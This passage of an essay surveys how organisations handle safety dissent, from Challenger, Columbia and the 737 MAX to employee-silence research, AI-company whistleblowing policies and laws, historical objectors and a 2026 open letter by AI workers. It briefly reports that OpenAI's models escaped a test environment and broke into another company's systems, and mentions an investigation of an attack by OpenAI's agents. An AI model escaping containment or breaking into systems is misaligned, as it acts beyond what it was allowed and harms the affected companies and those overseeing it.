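After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the joint and created a safety office at its headquarters. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* during ascent and struck the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles many times without causing a disaster. Vaughan describes how, a few days after *Columbia* was lost, the programme manager held up a piece of foam and said "We were comfortable with it". She argues that someone in his position might have said the same about O-rings in 1985.

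The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA staff tried three times during the flight to get military photographs of the wing. The engineers assessing the damage sent their request to a manager in the engineering department, who could not grant it. It should have gone to the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. The other two requests reached the Defense Department informally. When Linda Ham, who led the management team, heard of a request for photographs, she asked several managers, but not the engineers assessing the damage, whether anyone had a formal requirement for them. She then had the request withdrawn.

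The engineers then had to show that photographs were essential, which was hard to do without having any. Like the engineers at Thiokol, they had to prove that there was danger. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but never sent it. He told the investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. *Columbia* broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The board judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had understood the damage early enough, so the photographs could have led to a rescue.

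The board's report supports Vaughan's theory but is not an independent test of it, because she worked for the board as a researcher and wrote a chapter of the report. The emails and the withdrawn request are better evidence, since they do not depend on anyone's theory. They suggest that although NASA had repaired a joint and added an office, an engineer with a concern still needed to know whom to ask and how to word the request so that it would count.

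### The 737 MAX and the delegated regulator

NASA decided on its own whether to fly, but an airliner needs the agreement of both its manufacturer and a regulator. Boeing equipped its 737 MAX with software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered the software on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and 346 people died.

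The US Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft, but under a long-standing arrangement Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the agency's behalf. Investigators for the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several of the employees authorised to act for the regulator knew about this test, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had told the agency. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing offered regulators the good record of a similar system on a military tanker as evidence, although the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about.

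Jensen and Meckling's case for delegating applies here, because Boeing's engineers knew far more about the aircraft than any official could. But their case depends on a good control system, and that condition was harder to meet because Boeing paid and promoted the employees who were checking it. Splitting the responsibility also gave both sides an excuse, since Boeing could point to the certificate and the agency could say that Boeing had withheld information.

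The aftermath of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes fit the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration and agreed to a settlement of more than $2.5 billion. Prosecutors charged one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

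### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce disasters however well people run them. These are systems whose parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee, and in which a failure spreads before anyone has time to understand it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room made it appear closed. The operators reasonably concluded that the reactor had too much water, and reduced the cooling water it needed.

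Perrow thought that adding safety devices could make matters worse, because each one can interact with other parts of the system. He also thought that fast-moving failures require strict central control, so that everyone responds immediately in the prescribed way, while unforeseen failures require people on the spot to be free to decide for themselves. An organisation that faces both kinds cannot fully provide for either. He concluded that countries should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

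Karlene Roberts and colleagues at Berkeley asked instead why some dangerous organisations have so few accidents. From the mid-1980s they spent long periods with air traffic controllers, at a nuclear plant and aboard American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets within seconds of one another on a crowded deck. On the carriers, they found that even the most junior sailor on deck was expected to suspend flying at once, without asking a superior, if he saw a danger. Officers might review his judgement later, but they would not punish him for an honest mistake. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who developed these findings into a general theory of high-reliability organisations, retell the story of a sailor who reported that he had lost a tool on deck. His superiors diverted every aircraft in the air to bases on land until the tool was found, and honoured the sailor in a ceremony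 the next day.

This is a pure case of stop authority, and it partly answers Perrow's dilemma, because the crew follow a strict hierarchy in routine work but let whoever sees the danger take over in an emergency. It also depends on the danger being visible, halts usually lasting only minutes, and no competitor winning customers during the pause. Where stopping is more disruptive, organisations tend to restrict it. In Toyota's factories any worker can pull a cord to signal a fault, but the production line halts only if a team leader cannot deal with it before the car reaches the end of that worker's section. A similar restriction would follow from the one-key-or-two calculation in the formal models when false alarms are common and disruptive.

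Kroll and colleagues observe that the two schools both attribute accidents to complexity but disagree about whether more controls reduce the danger or add to it. They side with the engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that a control can help if its designers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system. A redesign that removes the hazard is better still, since it reduces both the danger and the complexity.

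### Nuclear weapons records as a test

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified records of how the United States handled its nuclear weapons. He chose nuclear weapons as a hard case for Perrow's theory because the armed forces had money, discipline, backup systems and every reason to be careful, and no accidental nuclear detonation had ever occurred.

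He found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that rang at other bases in the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway with his headlights flashing.

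Another case supports Perrow's suspicion of backups. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In 1968 a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed several miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the base, the loss of contact might have been mistaken for an attack.

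Sagan concluded that the records fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that commands often hid or explained away their mistakes, which kept others from learning from them. Defenders of the Berkeley research could answer that somebody did drive to the runway, and that reliable organisations catch errors in time. Both readings fit, and the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show which is right. An organisation with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year has a 74 per cent chance of getting through 30 years without one, but a 63 per cent chance of at least one over a century.

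### Launches that went well

Accident investigators seldom examine the files of flights that landed safely. Because the shuttle broke up after Thiokol's engineers objected, their objection looks like an unmistakable warning. But Hardy told the Commission that the teleconference was much like discussions before many earlier launches, and Mulloy said that his level dealt with many problems that it never passed up to Aldrich. If they were right, an investigator would need to know how often engineers had objected, given way and turned out to be wrong. The witnesses also knew the outcome and had reputations to protect, which may be why Lovingood and Reinartz remembered the same telephone call so differently.

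A researcher can reduce the first problem by studying ordinary operations. Vaughan later wrote a book about air traffic control, which she calls her negative case because controllers mostly get it right (Vaughan 2024). She also had a partial remedy for the second problem. In *Theorizing disaster*, she explains that correcting her own early mistakes about *Challenger* led her to mistakes in the documentary record. But few people have compared safe and unsafe organisations that do the same work under the same pressure, so it is hard to say which of the carriers' habits keep their crews alive.

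### Lessons for AI companies

Kroll and colleagues apply this research to AI. They argue that developers mostly try to make the model itself safer, but disasters often happen when every part works as intended. They see familiar warning signs in AI companies, including constant haste, hostility to bad news, and safety reviews that cannot block a release.

Building a better safety culture is an obvious response, but they warn against treating culture as a component to install, because they think it grows out of who has power and what the organisation rewards. A company that appoints an official critic may gain only the appearance of scrutiny if that person lacks independence, information or influence. They take *Challenger* as the extreme case, since Thiokol permitted dissent and Boisjoly himself said that he had had his say. They argue that an organisation needs to agree beforehand to treat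 a given concern as decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again when the decision is made.

Their example of such an agreement comes from companies that run large websites. Managers decide in advance how much downtime they will tolerate, and once a service has used up this "error budget", its engineers can delay new features until it is stable again. Executives can usually overrule them, but an override is embarrassing and requires a written review.

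The example is less encouraging than it sounds, because a website's owner loses money during an outage and the rule therefore protects the company's own interests. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with those interests, the pressure must come from outside, for instance from regulators. Outages are also easy to count, whereas a company that fears causing a pandemic must set its limit on something that happens earlier, such as successful attacks in testing. If the invented company had agreed in January to postpone any release whose filter failed more than five times in 200 attempts, the nine failures the evaluator found would have stopped the release in March, unless the chief executive was willing to overrule the limit in writing.

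## Surveys and interviews on speaking up at work

Investigators found Rodney Rocha's unsent email about *Columbia* because they searched NASA's files after the disaster. Most unspoken concerns leave no record, so researchers have to ask employees about them.

### Fear and futility

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Eighty-five per cent remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important matter with a boss. Explaining why, 30 per cent said they feared that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, and almost as many feared damaging a relationship. A quarter thought that speaking up would achieve nothing, and slightly fewer feared punishment.

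These figures are rough, because each person accounts for 2.5 percentage points and the 40 were not a random sample. They also don't show how often people keep quiet, since one occasion in a career was enough to count. But the reasons matter when designing a remedy. A promise not to dismiss people who speak up addresses only the fear of punishment. It would not stop the evaluator's colleagues from finding her tiresome, or give her reason to believe that anyone would read a second report when nobody on the committee had seen the first.

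James Detert and Amy Edmondson interviewed nearly 200 people at a large high-technology company, and about half said it did not feel safe to speak up. Many relied on general rules about bosses that they had seldom tested. *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) describes five of these rules: the boss identifies with the way things are and will take criticism personally; nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution; nobody should go over the boss's head; nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others; and speaking up harms careers.

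The rule about data worked against Roger Boisjoly when he could not quantify the danger to *Challenger*, and Rocha was following the rule against going over the boss's head. In later surveys, Detert and Edmondson found that people who believed the rules more strongly also reported more silence, even after accounting for several other explanations. But the same people reported both their beliefs and their silence, so a generally discouraged employee might score high on both. If the rules do cause silence, a manager who welcomes criticism may still hear little of it because her staff learned to keep quiet in earlier jobs.

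### Psychological safety

Edmondson defined psychological safety in 1999 as a shared belief among a team's members "that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". These risks include asking a naive question, admitting a mistake and disagreeing with a colleague. She studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company for *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*. Members rated statements about their team, for instance that people often hold mistakes against one another. Teams that felt safer were more likely to ask for feedback and discuss errors, and tended to perform better. Edmondson distinguished safety from closeness, since members of a close team may avoid disagreeing to stay friends.

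A 2017 meta-analysis by Lance Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples, covering more than 22,000 people, and found that psychological safety is associated with sharing information, learning and better performance. Another, by Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan (2021), found that people who speak up a lot may still hold a lot back. For example, an employee may make suggestions every week and never mention the problem that worries her most. Psychological safety was more closely related to how much people held back, while believing they could influence things was more closely related to how much they said. This fits the distinction between fear and futility as reasons for silence. But most of the underlying studies are surveys, often with the same people rating both their team and their own behaviour, and combining the studies does not remove this weakness.

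Reported errors are harder to interpret than they seem, because the count depends on people's willingness to report errors as well as on how many they make. In an earlier study of eight hospital nursing units, Edmondson expected the better-led units to have fewer drug errors, but found that they had more on record. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to report and discuss errors. Suppose one unit makes 100 errors and reports 20 per cent of them, while another makes 60 and reports 60 per cent. The second unit makes fewer errors but has 36 on record, compared with 20 for the first. A positive correlation between psychological safety and reported errors could therefore mean that psychologically safe teams report more of their errors or that they make more. To tell which, a researcher needs a count of errors that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report them.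 An AI company could get one by planting known faults in its test results and seeing how many its staff report.

### Engineers who see a risk but cannot act

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes Alessia Vlasceanu's interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers readily identified risks such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to put in place. Vlasceanu calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers blamed deadlines, commercial pressure, box-ticking and rewards for speed.

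The university's announcement does not give the number of interviewees or explain how Vlasceanu recruited them. People who agree to a long interview about ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so the interviews would exaggerate awareness. Interviewees also have a motive to blame the organisation for what they did not do. Vlasceanu plans a larger survey, which could show how common the experience is.

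Earlier work with a different sample suggests the same thing. For *It's about power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, across five continents. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, and insecure jobs and company incentives limited what they felt able to do. The participants were also volunteers, and many did not work on AI.

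Will Orr and Jenny Davis interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia for a study published in 2020. The practitioners could describe the harm their systems might do, but tended to spread the responsibility for it among employers, lawmakers and users. They saw themselves as working within limits that more powerful people had set. *Excuses, Excuses*, which reviews several studies of this kind, connects their answers with the problem of many hands. It argues that developers feel responsible for more than their job descriptions cover, but lack a professional community in which to test their choices.

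*From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency*, a 2026 paper on military and surveillance uses of AI, argues that teaching researchers to reflect on such uses does little if they have no say over deployment. If that is right, ethics training would mainly put more people in the evaluator's position. But none of these interviews can show how much power the engineers really had. Someone who has never objected because she expects to fail may be right about her company, or she may be following one of the untested rules that Detert and Edmondson describe.

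### Asking staff at frontier AI companies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is running an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers what concerns they have, what stops them from raising those concerns, and whether they know of any channels for doing so. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results.

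Those results could be biased in either direction, because people with a grievance have more reason to answer and people afraid of discovery have less. AIWI campaigns for better protection, which may attract some employees and put off others. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI may not be able to tell whether one company accounts for most of the complaints. AIWI checks that respondents are genuine partly by asking about details that only insiders would know, which seems sensible but cannot rule out a well-informed impostor.

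*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes employees from an earlier anonymous survey by OAISIS, the group that became AIWI. One expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" instead of dismissal. Another knew of no way to report to the government and believed that doing so would break a confidentiality agreement. *Call on AI companies*, a campaign post about whistleblowing policies, also quotes the first employee, so the two documents are not independent evidence. Both quote selected employees without showing how typical they are.

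The best-known interviews are older and come from a report that the US State Department commissioned from a company called Gladstone AI. Its staff spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, describes people who worried about lax safety but thought they would lose influence over later decisions if they went public. This third reason for silence is respectable, but someone can use it to justify never speaking up. The report contains only selected excerpts and doesn't identify the speakers or their companies. The companies have also changed greatly since then, so the interviews are weak evidence about their staff today.

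### What a company channel offers

OpenAI has had an anonymous reporting line since April 2024 and published a revised *Raising Concerns Policy* in January 2026. The policy covers staff, contractors and interns, and forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, which it defines as having a reasonable belief.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Fraud, harassment, or an intentional breach of AI policy | Unsafe model behaviour or weak safeguards |
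| What the company does | Investigates whether someone broke a law or policy | Checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| Status | Investigation | Explicitly not a formal investigation |
| Timetable | Acknowledgement within two working days, and normally an update within 30 days | No fixed deadline |

For safety concerns, OpenAI's Compliance team consults experts, then either concludes that the right people are dealing with the matter or passes it upwards, possibly as far as the board's Safety and Security Committee. This would suit the invented evaluator rather well, because the procedure includes checking whether the decision-makers had sufficient information, and her complaint is that the release committee saw two lines instead of four pages. But if the committee had read all four pages and released the model anyway, Compliance could reasonably close the case.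 The policy gives her a way to raise concerns but no authority to stop the release, and because it sets no deadline, the review could easily finish after the model is released on Thursday.

Employees also have to believe that an internal channel is independent. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's earlier arrangements because reports went through the legal team, which would also defend the company. Compliance may be better placed to receive reports, but it too is part of the company. The policy does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. Employers need that exception, but it covers many of the subtle consequences that employees may fear.

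Anthropic has published a policy too. Companies answered questions about their rules for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), and four said they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring certainty. These answers are self-reported. AIWI rates companies on how openly they publish such policies, but not on how well the policies work.

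### Going outside the company

OpenAI's policy lets staff report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first. It does not generally give them the same freedom to talk to journalists or outside researchers, and OpenAI (2026) says confidentiality agreements still forbid revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. For most other purposes, employees have to rely on the law, and their legal position depends on where they work.

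California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI companies whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The evaluator would qualify, but a salesperson who overheard her talking about the nine failures probably would not. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

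Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, also object to SB 53's threshold. The law protects warnings about a danger only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The objection is fair but incomplete, because the law also protects reports that a company has violated SB 53, for instance by ignoring its own published safety framework. An employee may find such a violation easier to show than the likely size of a disaster.

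The European Union's general whistleblower directive covers a wider range of people, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act. An employee may report to her company or directly to an authority. The directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report did not lead to proper action in time or when the public is in imminent danger. Its main weakness for AI is that it covers only breaches of law, so an employee has to connect a new danger to an existing rule.

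The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes Grassley's attempt in late September to pass his bill by unanimous consent. The bill was still pending in early November, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January 2027. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) cites a co-author's office as saying that a separate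 House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules. That could affect California's protections before any federal ones exist.

The main argument against stronger whistleblower laws is that they could expose trade secrets. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have made this argument in lobbying against laws that contain whistleblower protections. Wilson and colleagues reply that an employee can often describe a danger without revealing how a model works, and that a law can allow secret details to be shared only with government officials. This answers the worry about competitors fairly well, provided the officials can keep the material secure.

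Employees who act together may have another protection. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (2026) notes that US labour law protects two or more workers who organise over working conditions, even without a recognised union. Staffing for safety teams might count as a working condition, but a model's danger to the public might not. The law also excludes supervisors, so it would probably not help the manager who wrote the two lines.

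### What happened to people who spoke up

AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* collects 22 cases from frontier AI and other large technology companies, chosen from more than 70. In six cases, the insider is named. All six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and AIWI finds that some change at the company followed in every case. Three later founded organisations, one still works for the company, and one won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed. In the other 16 cases, insiders went to journalists anonymously.

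This is a poor guide to an employee's chances. An advocacy group chose the cases, did not ask the companies for their side, and could only include concerns that became public, so it probably missed both people who spoke up and got nowhere and people whose manager listened and fixed the problem. The finding that all six began internally may also not hold more widely. *Call on AI companies* cites better evidence from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays for information about financial wrongdoing. Three-quarters of the people who received awards had first tried to resolve the matter inside their organisation. But that figure covers only successful informants, whose companies had mostly failed to act. Rewards can also encourage people to skip the internal step. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) warns companies of this risk in a Justice Department programme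 that pays only for information the government does not already have.

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, the company told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that the three deny having gone beyond their jobs. Koch founded AIWI, so he is not a neutral witness. One of the three had been a point of contact for outside evaluators investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents.

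An outsider cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages, but the case shows a gap in the rules. OpenAI's policy protects reports to public authorities and treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, but an employee whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator needs to know exactly what she is authorised to say. Other employees also have to interpret the dismissals without knowing the facts. Some may conclude that following procedure will keep them safe, and others that it is wiser to say nothing to evaluators.

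A legal right can also take years to enforce. US aviation workers have been protected from retaliation since 2000, and may refuse work that they reasonably believe would break safety regulations. But Wilson and colleagues describe a Boeing employee whose retaliation complaint took the Labor Department nearly four years to investigate. He died three years later with the case still unresolved. They propose letting employees go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days. That would help someone who has lost her job, but an AI company could release a model, replace it and begin training the next one in those 180 days.

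Better evidence about internal channels would have to come from the companies. They could publish how many safety concerns staff raise each year, how many of these change a decision, and how many of the people who raised them are still employed a year later. *Call on AI companies* says that many companies already publish outcome statistics like these. A company that reported 50 concerns might well be safer than one that reported five, because its staff may be more willing to speak up, as in Edmondson's study of nurses.

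## Case histories of scientists, officers and employees who acted

Historians study individual cases to try to learn how one person's objection changes a decision, or fails to, which even good company statistics would not show. They ask what the person knew, what power the role gave, what the person did and what changed afterwards. They also have to judge what would have happened if the person had done nothing, which is usually the least certain part.

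### Scientists who objected to the atomic bomb

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of the year he had learned that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. He asked to leave Los Alamos and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

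Rotblat could affect the project only by withholding his own work, and there is no sign that his departure delayed the first test, seven months later. His departure could not influence his colleagues either, because he had agreed to tell them he was leaving out of worry for his wife in Poland. Most of this account comes from an essay he published in 1985, four decades after the events. He had more influence later through the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with him.

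William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years of safety research there, sees Rotblat as a model. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders recommends that anyone joining a race write down beforehand the conditions under which they would stop. Rotblat seems to have had such a condition in mind and noticed when it was met. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason but stayed after it no longer applied.

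Other scientists stayed and objected. James Franck had joined the project's Chicago laboratory on condition that he could put his views on the bomb's use to someone at the highest level. On 11 June 1945, he and six colleagues, including Leo Szilard, signed a report now known as the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed to prevent an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see the Secretary of War. On 16 June, a panel of four senior physicists advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war, but admitted that they had "no claim to special competence" in political and military questions.

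On 17 July, the day after the first test, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. The surviving covering letters show that the petition passed from the laboratory's director to an army colonel and then to General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project. Groves held it until 1 August, a week after the order to bomb had gone out, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. Saunders writes instead that the petition went to James Byrnes, who had become Secretary of State two weeks before it was signed.

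Truman would probably have gone ahead even if he had seen Szilard's petition. Groves later described Truman's decision as one of "noninterference" with plans already under way, and a petition gives a president little reason to interfere if his own advisers disagree with it. Franck and Szilard had a way to raise objections, but the people who controlled it had already made up their minds. The scientists also disagreed among themselves. In a poll of 150 at Szilard's laboratory that July, 15 per cent favoured using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. Another 46 per cent chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender, which some may have understood as an attack on a city.

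### Two officers and a possible nuclear war

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, a signals officer on board, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, then helped calm him down.

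The popular version, in which three officers had to agree before firing and Arkhipov alone voted no, differs from witnesses' accounts. Orlov described a conversation in which the political officer also took part. Arkhipov's 1997 account puts the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead firing their guns. Witnesses also disagree about whether Savitsky gave the order and what his instructions from Moscow allowed. Three other submarines on the same mission each carried a nuclear torpedo. None fired, and Arkhipov was not aboard any of them. This suggests that a launch was unlikely even without him, although B-59 may have been under more pressure than the others.

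Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve many more missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing. He later admitted he had not been sure. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

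Petrov's role gave him the right to decide what to report, much like the manager in the invented company who chose what went into the two lines. He had no power to launch anything. Sceptics point out that Soviet commanders would have wanted radar confirmation before retaliating, and that several people above Petrov could have stopped the process. His defenders answer that the leadership was unusually afraid of a surprise attack that autumn and would have had only minutes to decide. Petrov thought his colleagues, who were professional soldiers, might have passed the warning on as real.

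Both sides could be right. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the other duty officers would have reported an attack, that the leaders had a 10 per cent chance of believing such a report, and that, if they believed it, they had a 20 per cent chance of retaliating before radar disproved it. The chance that Petrov prevented a nuclear war would be 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 per cent. He would then very probably have made no difference, but few people have made a decision with a higher expected value.

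### A reviewer with the power to say no

In September 1960, the company Richardson-Merrell applied to the US Food and Drug Administration to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey had worked at the agency for about a month, and her superiors gave her the application because they expected it to be easy. Under the law of the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, found the safety data poor, so she declared the application incomplete, and did so again each time the company resubmitted it.

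In early 1961 Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing thalidomide for the US Food and Drug Administration, read a letter in a British medical journal linking the drug to nerve damage. She did not know that it caused birth defects, but she asked the company applying to sell it to show that it was safe in pregnancy. The company contacted the agency about 50 times and complained to her superiors, who supported her. In November 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia connected the drug with babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and the company withdrew its application the following March.

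Frances Kelsey's effect is much easier to estimate than Petrov's, because thalidomide was sold in other countries. West Germany had several thousand affected children, while the United States, with more than three times the population, had 17 known cases. The comparison somewhat exaggerates her effect, since West Germans had been able to buy the drug for four years and Americans would have had it for less than one. But she probably spared at least hundreds of children. She had no power over the company's so-called trials, in which it gave more than 2.5 million tablets to American doctors.

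Kelsey needed persistence more than heroism because the burden of proof was on the company. She could say no without proving that the drug was dangerous, whereas Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove that launching *Challenger* was unsafe. Congress strengthened reviewers' position in 1962 by abolishing automatic approval and requiring evidence that a drug works. The reform also had a less visible drawback. The pharmacologist William Wardell argued in the 1970s that Americans were waiting years longer than the British for useful new medicines. A patient who dies for lack of an unapproved drug seldom knows whom to blame, so a reviewer has more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one.

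### A profession that paused itself

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. Some worried that this recombinant DNA might make a common gut bacterium cause a new disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to join them in postponing two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, to write safety rules.

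As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied with the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions that were stricter for experiments with higher estimated risk. In June 1976 the NIH turned these into binding rules for the researchers it funded.

Berg and his co-authors had an advantage over Szilard because they controlled the work they were worried about. Each could stop the experiments in his own laboratory without anyone's permission. Few laboratories had yet mastered the technique, everyone knew which ones had, and a researcher who ignored the pause risked losing reputation and funding. Nobody was close to selling a product. The pause also had a foreseeable end, since the letter called for a meeting early the next year.

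Asilomar probably did not prevent an outbreak. Later experiments suggested that the risks were much lower than Berg's group had feared, and the NIH began to relax its rules within a few years. The pause was still reasonable given what the scientists knew in 1974, and it delayed their work by only a few months. Critics more often object that the organisers left biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda, and that people living near the laboratories had almost no say.

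### Google's employees and Project Maven

In 2017 Google agreed to help the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. The following spring more than 4,000 employees, just under 5 per cent of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to withdraw and to promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In a separate protest, nine engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed for other sensitive government work, and the company postponed the feature.

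None of these employees had the authority to end the contract, but Google's managers needed to keep scarce engineers and avoid bad publicity. In June 2018 they announced that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. They also published a set of AI principles, which ruled out designing AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

The Defense Department continued Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir, so Google was replaceable in the same way as Glover's scientist. In February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. The employees had changed their company's conduct for several years, but had little effect on the technology's use in war, and managers could reverse the change without asking them. A contract with the employees, or a rule requiring the board to approve any change, would have been harder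 to undo.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026 employees of several competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The signatories say that AI could greatly improve the future but that a good outcome is not guaranteed. They say the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They argue that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

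The workers do not ask anyone to slow down now. They also do not promise to do anything themselves, such as refusing certain work or pausing if their rivals pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the workers, as saying that they "don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later.

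The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list from the first day, lists 1,134 people, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the letter in early August. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of staff who had signed by the first evening.

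| Company | Signatories | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
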